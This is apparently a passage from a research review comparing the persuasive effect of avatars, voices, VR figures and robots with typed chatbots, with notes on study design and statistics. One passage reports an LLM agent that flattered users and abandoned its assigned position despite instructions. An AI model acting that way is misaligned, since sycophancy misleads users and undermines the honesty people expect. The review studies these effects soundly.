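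The shopping task involved no real purchase, so a hint about the right answer could easily change people's choices. Saying "I could buy refills" aloud to a friendly voice may have made the purpose of the task more obvious, or served as a rehearsal for it. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities, and comparison with the group that had no conversation can't rule out either.

It matters less that the preregistered list left out the individual avatar–text comparisons. Comparing the unnamed woman with the chatbot is an obvious way to test embodiment, so it doesn't look like a comparison picked for its result. The researchers had more freedom in choosing which outcome to emphasize. They corrected for testing four avatars within each outcome, but not for testing many outcomes, and only the shopping score improved with every avatar. An independent team should repeat the experiment with that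 score, or preferably a real purchase, as the single main outcome.

### Smaller experiments that found no difference

*Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent* (Schulman and Bickmore, 2009) compared an animated character with plain text in trying to convince 47 people of the benefits of exercise. The character spoke in a synthetic voice and used gestures and facial expressions. Participants chose every reply from a short menu. They tapped their choice on a touchscreen in the text version, but said it aloud to the character while a hidden researcher selected it.

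Scripting the dialogue allows more control over wording than using an LLM. The two versions used the same dialogue apart from small changes to 2% of the agent's lines, so differences in wording can't explain the result.

Before and after the main conversation, participants ranked ten statements by how much they would matter in a decision to start exercising. The researchers converted the rankings to a score from 1 to 10, with higher scores for people who gave more weight to the benefits. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had a few minutes of small talk with the agent beforehand.

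| Version | People | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no small talk | 13 | 0.41 |
| Text, small talk | 12 | 0.20 |
| Animated character, no small talk | 9 | 0.83 |
| Animated character, small talk | 13 | −0.03 |

Scores rose by an average of about 0.3 with both the character and text, and the difference between the two was not significant. Small talk made the agent less persuasive (p = 0.03). Without small talk, the character had twice the effect of text, but the groups had only 9 and 13 people, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

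People's opinions of the argument were a poor guide to its effect. They rated it highest, 6.56 out of 7, when the animated character presented it after small talk, but that was the only version in which scores did not rise.

A newer experiment also found no significant difference between formats. In *Future You* (2025), Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues let people talk with a simulation of themselves 30 years older. Their system aged each participant's face in a photo and used Claude 4 to invent memories for the older self. They randomly assigned 92 people to four groups of 23: text, a clone of their own voice, an animated avatar with the cloned voice, or a neutral voice that did not play their future self.

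The outcome was future self-continuity, or how connected people feel to the person they will become. This is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because it reflects a change in how people see themselves rather than agreement with a position. Compared with the neutral voice, the cloned voice raised continuity by 0.76 points, the avatar by 0.74 and text by 0.60. The avatar made the future self slightly more vivid than the other formats, but it was the only one that did not significantly improve how positively people felt about that self.

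Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than how compelling the conversation feels. Participants who found the conversation more persuasive tended to change more (r = 0.39), but some may have called it persuasive because they had noticed a change in themselves. The text group also saw the aged portrait, so the study did not test the effect of seeing a face.

The formats may have affected what people talked about. Career planning was the largest topic in the text conversations (53%), while participants using voice or avatars spent more time on personal reflection. When participants are free to steer the conversation, differences between interfaces may therefore reflect differences in topic.

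Neither of these null results is strong evidence that embodiment makes no difference. The confidence interval for the unnamed woman's advantage over text implies a standard error of about 0.146 products. Dividing that by √(2/95) gives a standard deviation of about 1.0 for the adjusted scores, so her advantage of 0.398 products is about 0.4 standard deviations. With 23 people per group, *Future You* had 80% power only for differences of about 0.83 standard deviations, and would have had only about a 27% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.4. Schulman and Bickmore's experiment had similar limits.

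### Feeling present with an agent and thinking well of it

Virtual reality should give the strongest evidence for an effect of social presence, because the agent seems to share a room with the user. *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024) tested this with 60 people and a health coach that ran on GPT-4. Forty participants wore a headset and spoke with a human figure that sat in a virtual living room, followed them with its gaze and moved its lips as it talked. The other 20 typed to a coach with the same instructions.

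The researchers measured presence on scales from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Virtual reality | Typed chat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in the place | 3.57 | 2.35 | below 0.001 |
| Feeling of sharing a place with the coach | 3.49 | 2.58 | below 0.001 |
| Feeling of psychological connection with the coach | 3.16 | 2.81 | 0.03 |

Virtual reality strongly increased participants' feeling of being somewhere else, but it increased their feeling of connection with the coach much less. The coach took several seconds to answer, which may have made the conversation feel less natural.

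At the end, the researchers offered everyone a snack as a thank-you and secretly noted whether it was healthy. This was a good measure because people were choosing something they would actually eat and did not know the choice was part of the study. But Lim and colleagues analysed the snacks only among people who had used virtual reality, to test whether matching the coach's gender to the participant's made a difference. People with a coach of the opposite gender chose healthy snacks somewhat more often, but the evidence was borderline, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.064 in two tests of this pattern.

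Those results can't show whether virtual reality changed snack choices compared with text. In their review of earlier work, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn describe the later journal version of the study as finding greater presence but no reliable increase in healthy choices. With 40 people in one group and 20 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. If about half of people would normally choose a healthy snack, virtual reality would have to change that share by about 38 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

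An avatar can also make people think less of an agent. In the survival experiment by Wang and colleagues, 20 students rated the animated man's competence at 3.54 out of 7 and the text agent's at 4.26 (p = 0.01). Seventeen found the text agent useful for the task, but only eight said the same of the animated man.

Six students complained that the animated man gave in too easily or repeated their own views back to them, and two made such complaints about the text agent. Both prompts told the model to be hard to convince, but it often praised the user and immediately dropped its own position. Wang and colleagues suggest that flattery seems less sincere when it comes from a friendly human figure, so having a body can make an agent less credible, although it would normally have the opposite effect.

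The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers tested six aspects of credibility and found a significant difference only in competence. Correcting for six tests raises its p-value from 0.01 to about 0.06. The different crash scenarios could also explain the result. All of the students lived in Singapore, where it is hot all year, so they may have been better at spotting bad advice about the desert, which only the animated man discussed.

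Even if the animated man really was less credible, he may have been just as persuasive. In the spoken feminism experiment, flattery was associated with higher ratings of the chatbot, but the data did not show a link to larger changes of opinion.

Other comparisons of embodiment measure learning or enjoyment. *Effects of Embodiment and Personality in LLM-Based Conversational Agents* (Sonlu, Bendiksen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that explained scientific topics. One version had dialogue only, another added an animated human, and a third also expressed its personality through movement. People responded well to all three and found agents with stronger personality traits more engaging. The agents were designed to inform, so the study has no persuasion result.

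### Robots

In *Does Embodiment Still Matter?*, Biswas and Murray had 32 people talk with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and with an AI on a laptop. Both used the same LLM and a synthetic voice. Participants rated the robot as more natural, more engaging and more comfortable to talk with, and they all preferred it.

The experiment is strong evidence that people liked the robot, but not that robots persuade better than typed chat. The laptop also spoke, so there was no text condition, and the experiment measured only the user's experience. Every participant met both agents, which probably made the contrast between a moving robot and an ordinary laptop more striking. The novelty of talking with a robot may also have made people like it more.

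Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, did measure persuasion. Twelve people made three imaginary decisions with a Pepper robot that ran on a version of GPT-4. They divided 100 Swiss francs among three charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each decision, the robot argued for the option the person had given the least, and the person could then change the split.

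Participants followed the robot's suggestion in 22 of 36 cases (61%), most often for the meal (9 of 12), then the lessons (7 of 12) and the charities (6 of 12). The study found no change in their general attitudes toward these subjects.

The 61% does not measure the robot's persuasive effect, because there was no comparison group that reconsidered without the robot. People who reconsider are also likely to give more to the option that started with the smallest share. The robot usually asked people to move only 10 of their 100 francs, or one or two of their 20 lessons, and they may have agreed to such a small change just to be polite.

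The pilot is more useful as a warning about equipment. The speech system got at least one word wrong in 92 of 234 spoken messages, and the robot paused for about three seconds before each reply. Most of the errors did not disrupt the conversation, but some participants found the delays tiring. If a study compared a slow robot with a typed chatbot that replied instantly, any difference in persuasion could come from the delay as well as the robot's body.

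The paper gives another example of ratings not matching behaviour. One participant said afterwards that the robot was not persuasive at all, but had followed all three of its suggestions.

Members of the same team later used this kind of task online. In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues tested 113 people with an on-screen agent, and varied the information the agent had about itself, the user and the subject. They found partial support for the idea that an agent is more persuasive when it has more information about the user and the subject. Information about its own role and personality had no significant effect. The experiment did not vary the agent's body, so it did not test whether a robot would be more persuasive.

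Researchers could run the missing test fairly easily with the same task. They could randomly assign people to get advice from a robot, get advice from a typed chatbot with the same model and instructions, or reconsider their decision without advice.

### Embodiment results by study

Only the first three rows of this table compare an embodied agent with typed chat on persuasion itself.

| Study | Interface | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
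|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, unnamed woman | speaking avatar | typed chatbot | low-packaging choices, 0–4 | 0.40 higher |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, unnamed woman | speaking avatar | typed chatbot | environmental attitudes, 1–7 | no significant difference |
| Schulman and Bickmore | animated speaking character | scripted text | importance of exercise benefits | no significant difference |
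| Albrecht and colleagues | avatar of future self | text version with portrait | connection to future self | no significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | figure in virtual reality | typed chatbot | presence | higher |
| Lim and colleagues | figure in virtual reality | coach of the same or opposite gender | healthy snack choice | borderline; no comparison with text |
| Wang and colleagues | animated speaking man | typed chatbot | perceived competence, 1–7 | 0.72 lower |
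| Sonlu and colleagues | animated human | dialogue only | personality, learning and experience | positive for all versions |
| Biswas and Murray | Pepper robot | speaking laptop | user experience | higher |
| Vonschallen and colleagues, pilot | Pepper robot | none | changed decisions | followed 22 of 36 suggestions |
| Vonschallen and colleagues, online | agent on a screen | same agent with different knowledge | changed decisions | partial support for an effect of knowledge |

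## Separating voice, appearance and content

The avatar that influenced shopping choices more than typed chat did had a picture and a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing. To learn which of these features helped, researchers have to vary them separately. A face is fairly easy to vary on its own, but speech is harder to isolate because it also changes how much the agent says, how long that takes and what people say back.

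### Crossing speech with a visible figure

In a crossed design, researchers assign each feature at random, independently of the others. Two features give four groups, since people either type or speak with the agent and its figure is either hidden or shown. The earlier invented experiment had only two of these groups, typed chat without a figure (8 points over the control group) and the speaking avatar (10 points). This table adds invented results for the other two.

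| | Figure hidden | Figure shown | Effect of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed exchange | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Spoken exchange | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Effect of speech | +2 | +5 | |

The main effect of a feature is its average effect across both versions of the other feature. Speech adds 2 points when the figure is hidden and 5 when it is visible, so its main effect is 3.5 points. The main effect of the figure is −1.5 points. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here the interaction is the difference between the two effects of speech, 5 − 2 = 3 points.

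In this example, the face distracts people who are reading but makes no difference to people who are listening. The avatar's 2-point advantage over typed chat comes entirely from speech, so the team could have left the face out. A reader who saw only the main effect of the face could wrongly conclude that a face makes a speaking agent less persuasive.

A regression for the four groups gives the same breakdown:

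later score = b0 + b1 × speech + b2 × figure + b3 × speech × figure + b4 × earlier score + error

Here b1 is 2, b2 is −3 and b3 is 3. They add up to 2, the avatar's advantage over typed chat.

Detecting an interaction takes far more participants than detecting a main effect of similar size. With n people in each group, the standard error is √(1/n) standard deviations for a main effect and √(4/n) for an interaction. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, detecting the 3.5-point main effect of speech with 80% power takes about 400 people per group, and detecting the 3-point interaction takes about 2,180. If earlier and later opinions correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces these numbers to about 145 and 785.

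A simpler design adds one feature at a time. In *Future You*, a study by Albrecht and colleagues, the text and voice groups both saw a still portrait of their older self, and the avatar group saw the portrait move. Adding speech raised people's connection with their future self by an estimated 0.16 points and adding movement lowered it by 0.02, but the groups were too small to distinguish either change from zero. This design also can't show whether a moving face would have a different effect with typed replies.

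### Showing or hiding a face with the same voice

Researchers can now run the spoken conditions of a crossed design with a commercial chatbot. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a program that adds an animated figure to a voice service such as ChatGPT's. It moves the figure's mouth to match the sound from a browser tab. Researchers can hide the figure, show it motionless or animate it, which lets them separate the effect of a face from the effect of movement. Deskmate hides the figure during questionnaires so that all participants see the same screen when answering. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested it on users.

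Conversations can differ even when the voice and model are the same. If a face makes people friendlier, they will say different things and the AI will give different answers. The total effect of the face includes these changes, while the direct effect is what the face does when the words stay the same. Random assignment measures the total effect, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to add a face. To measure the direct effect, Hamada and Gu suggest playing everyone the same recording, but participants then can't reply.

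### What else changes when people speak

The same problem is larger with speech. Few people want to listen to a two-minute answer, so researchers usually shorten an agent's replies when it speaks. Moore and colleagues limited each audio clip to 30 seconds, or about 75 words. *Sensed but Not Told* limited its spoken chatbot to two sentences per reply.

Participants also say different things in different formats. They used more words in the spoken student debates and chose different topics in *Future You*, and the LLM's replies change in response.

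### How speech changes throughput

In the typed experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI produced long replies almost instantly, while the debaters had to type theirs. Switching to speech would slow down the AI and speed up the debaters.

The size of the change depends on how fast people talk. In *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006) report an average of 164 words a minute for telephone conversations, counting only the time in each speaker's own turns. Leaving out silent pauses raises the figure to 236. Average rates for different topics ranged from 152 to 170, so 150 is a convenient round number, though slightly slow.

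Silent reading is faster than speech, averaging 240 to 260 words a minute according to figures cited by Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021) in *A Lingering Question Addressed*. The table uses 250 for reading and 150 for speech, and assumes that each persuader's replies stay the same length when spoken.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Time to write | Time to read | Time to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
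| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | 71 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 13 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 13 seconds | 22 seconds |

In a text chat, a person gets about 250 words a minute from the AI and 30 from a human debater, counting the time spent waiting for replies and reading them. In a spoken conversation, they would get about 150 words a minute from either, not counting pauses for thought.

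Speech could remove the AI's lead in words over a whole conversation. In a typical typed conversation, the AI wrote about 1,800 words and the coached debaters about 280. If two speakers shared a 12-minute conversation equally, each would have time for about 900 words.

Two speakers who say the same number of words might still give different amounts of information. The unconstrained AI made about 2 fact-checkable claims per 100 words, and the coached debaters made about 1.7. At those rates, 900 spoken words would contain about 18 claims from the AI and 15 from a debater. The AI that had to keep its replies short made about 3.4 claims per 100 words, so it would make about 31 claims in 900 words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so differences in the number of claims could affect persuasion more than differences in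 word count.

The text results therefore do not predict who would win a spoken debate. Debaters are used to speaking, so they may make better points when they don't have to type, though they might also ramble. The AI could regain some of its speed by talking faster. Kuperman and colleagues found that people understood speech at 270 words a minute as well as at slower rates, although comprehension fell steeply at 315. At 270 words a minute, the AI could say its 294 words in 65 seconds, but people might not find a voice that fast persuasive, or even put up with it.

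### Equal words or equal time

Researchers can compare speech with text fairly by matching either the number of words or the time. Suppose people spend five minutes of a conversation listening to a spoken agent say 750 words. A text group matched on words reads 750 words in three minutes. A text group matched on time reads for five minutes and covers 1,250 words.

| Group | Agent's words | Listening or reading time | Effect over control |
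|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 750 | 5 minutes | 9 points |
| Typed, equal words | 750 | 3 minutes | 7 points |
| Typed, equal time | 1,250 | 5 minutes | 10 points |

Comparing speech and text with the same number of words tests whether people find the material more persuasive when they hear it than when they read it. Here, speech is more persuasive by 2 points. Giving both formats the same amount of time tests which persuades more in the five minutes someone is willing to give, and here text is more persuasive by 1 point. A psychologist studying the human voice needs equal words, while a charity choosing between a phone agent and a text agent probably needs equal time. A study with all three groups can make both comparisons, and the difference between the two typed groups shows how much the extra words added to persuasion.

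Listening to a reply takes longer than reading the same number of words, so people who listen might be more persuaded because they spend longer on the subject. Showing the typed replies gradually, at 150 words a minute, would remove that difference, but reading so slowly would irritate many people. Researchers also need to count the claims in both groups, because an agent might make a different number of claims in its 750 words when it speaks.

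### Video against a transcript

Political scientists have compared video with text using matched content. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans messages from 72 short clips. The first of their two experiments used political adverts, and the second used popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or see neither.

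| Outcome | Comparison | Political adverts | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event really happened | video and transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | video and transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message | transcript and no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that, for example, a senator had really said the words in the clip, but changed their opinion of the policy much less. Across all 72 messages, the largest estimated standardised effect on opinion was smaller than the smallest effect on confidence.

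Video persuaded people only slightly more than transcripts did, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The relative gain was large because the transcripts persuaded people so little. With the political adverts, video roughly doubled the effect. For a chatbot that already moves opinions by 12.9 points, a voice and face would matter little if they add a fixed 2 points, but a great deal if they multiply the effect. These experiments can't show which is more likely, since nobody could reply to the messages.

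Wittenberg and colleagues also note that a transcript is a dull way to present an argument, so a well-written article might have narrowed the gap. The large effect on belief may matter little for chatbots, because an animated agent is not evidence that anything happened.

### Attentive listening over video

*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that good listeners are more persuasive, which also lies behind many friendly avatars. Trained professional canvassers spoke by video for about 10 minutes with each of 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers independently randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement.

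The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects were still present five weeks later. Attentive listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about the conversation, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

This is good evidence that people can like a persuader more without being more persuaded. It is less direct evidence about AI, because the canvassers in every group were human. They were also all visible and able to speak, so the experiment tested the effect of attentive listening rather than the presence of a face or voice.

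### Changing a chatbot's tone or adding an image

In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) varied emotional language and images independently. Their 344 participants first saw a happy picture of a polar bear with its cubs, a distressing one or no picture. They then had a three-minute typed chat with GPT-4o, which asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity in either an optimistic or a pessimistic tone. Afterwards, they decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

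People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, rated it as more competent and felt closer to it. They donated an average of €5.42 with the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 with the pessimistic one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The 95% confidence interval for the 60-cent difference runs from about −€0.17 to €1.37, so the optimistic tone could have had a worthwhile effect on donations that the study was too small to confirm.

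People who saw no picture gave the most, about €0.97 more than those who saw either picture, although the researchers had predicted that the happy image would increase donations. The clearest difference was between no picture and the distressing one (p = 0.01). When people then split another imaginary €10 between this charity and their own favourite, neither the tone nor the picture made a significant difference.

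Genç and colleagues found no interaction between tone and picture, but the test was weak. With about 57 people in each of the six groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the effect of tone differed by at least about €2.70 between two picture conditions. The experiment also can't show how people respond to an agent's face, because the pictures were of bears and appeared before the conversation.

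### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A headset or camera can also give an agent information that the user never typed or said. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their views. In two of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size after every turn, with instructions to infer how they felt and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about the sensors halfway through.

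| Outcome | Sensing off | Sensing on | Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before disclosure, 1–7 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 1.42 (0.66 to 2.17) |
| Shift toward the chatbot's position, all conversations | – | – | 0.57 (0.06 to 1.07) |
| Conversations with any shift toward the chatbot | 12 of 46 | 25 of 47 | 27 percentage points |

After disclosure, sensing raised persuasiveness ratings by only 0.33 points, which was not significant. The study found no clear evidence that its effect on opinions had changed. But disclosure always came before the last two conversations, so tiredness or practice could explain a change in ratings. Making the disclosure to a random half of participants at the start would separate its effect from those of tiredness and practice.

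Sensing also changed how the chatbot talked. With sensing on, an average of 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and the conversations were slightly shorter. The chatbot may have persuaded more because it made more statements and asked fewer questions, whether or not it read people's feelings correctly.

The instructions could also have had an effect without the measurements. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly every comparison when the model had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. This suggests that the model used the measurements, but it isn't evidence that the model understood them. A better control would give the model the same instructions with another person's measurements. If that worked equally well, accurate sensing could not explain the effect.

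### Why mediation analysis can't identify the cause

Researchers often try to explain an effect by measuring how people felt about the agent, a method called mediation analysis. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used it in their avatar experiment when they multiplied a by b for credibility. Suppose the invented avatar raises ratings of social presence by 1 point (a), and each extra point of presence goes with a 2-point change in opinion (b). The product is 2 points, which appears to explain the avatar's entire advantage over text.

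But only a comes from random assignment. If easygoing people rate any agent highly and also agree with it readily, b could be the same even if presence changed no one's opinion. The avatar's advantage could then come from something else, such as clearer emphasis on its main arguments, but the calculation would still attribute all 2 points to presence.

The order of the questions can make it harder to tell whether empathy affected donations. Genç and colleagues estimated that about half of the effect of pictures on donations passed through empathy for the cause (−€0.47, with an interval from −€0.85 to −€0.10). But participants rated their empathy after deciding how much to give, so someone who had just given €8 might report more empathy because it fitted their decision. Asking about empathy first would prevent this, but people could still feel more empathy because the conversation had already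 persuaded them.

Ratings can also reflect a general impression. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven strategies, although its instructions named only one. Its biggest lead was on a different strategy, helping people plan how to act. The researchers warn that the ratings may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". Someone who ran a mediation analysis on one of these ratings could easily mistake that strategy for the reason people donated.

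Adding the credibility rating to a regression doesn't solve the problem. Someone who finds a plain text chatbot highly credible may be more trusting than someone who gives an impressive avatar the same score. Comparing people with equal scores therefore means comparing different kinds of people, which loses the benefit of random assignment.

Changing the supposed cause of persuasion directly is a better test. Attentive listening improved opinions of the canvassers without increasing persuasion, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias reduced both trust and persuasion. Distrust may therefore reduce persuasion more than goodwill increases it, though the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

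To test whether social presence makes an avatar more persuasive, researchers could keep its words, face and voice the same and randomly vary whether it looks at the user. If eye contact increased both presence and persuasion, presence could be the reason, but eye contact might also have persuaded people by holding their attention. Raising presence in a second, unrelated way, such as having the avatar nod while the user speaks, would help to rule that out. If both methods increased presence but only eye contact changed opinions, presence would probably not be the reason.
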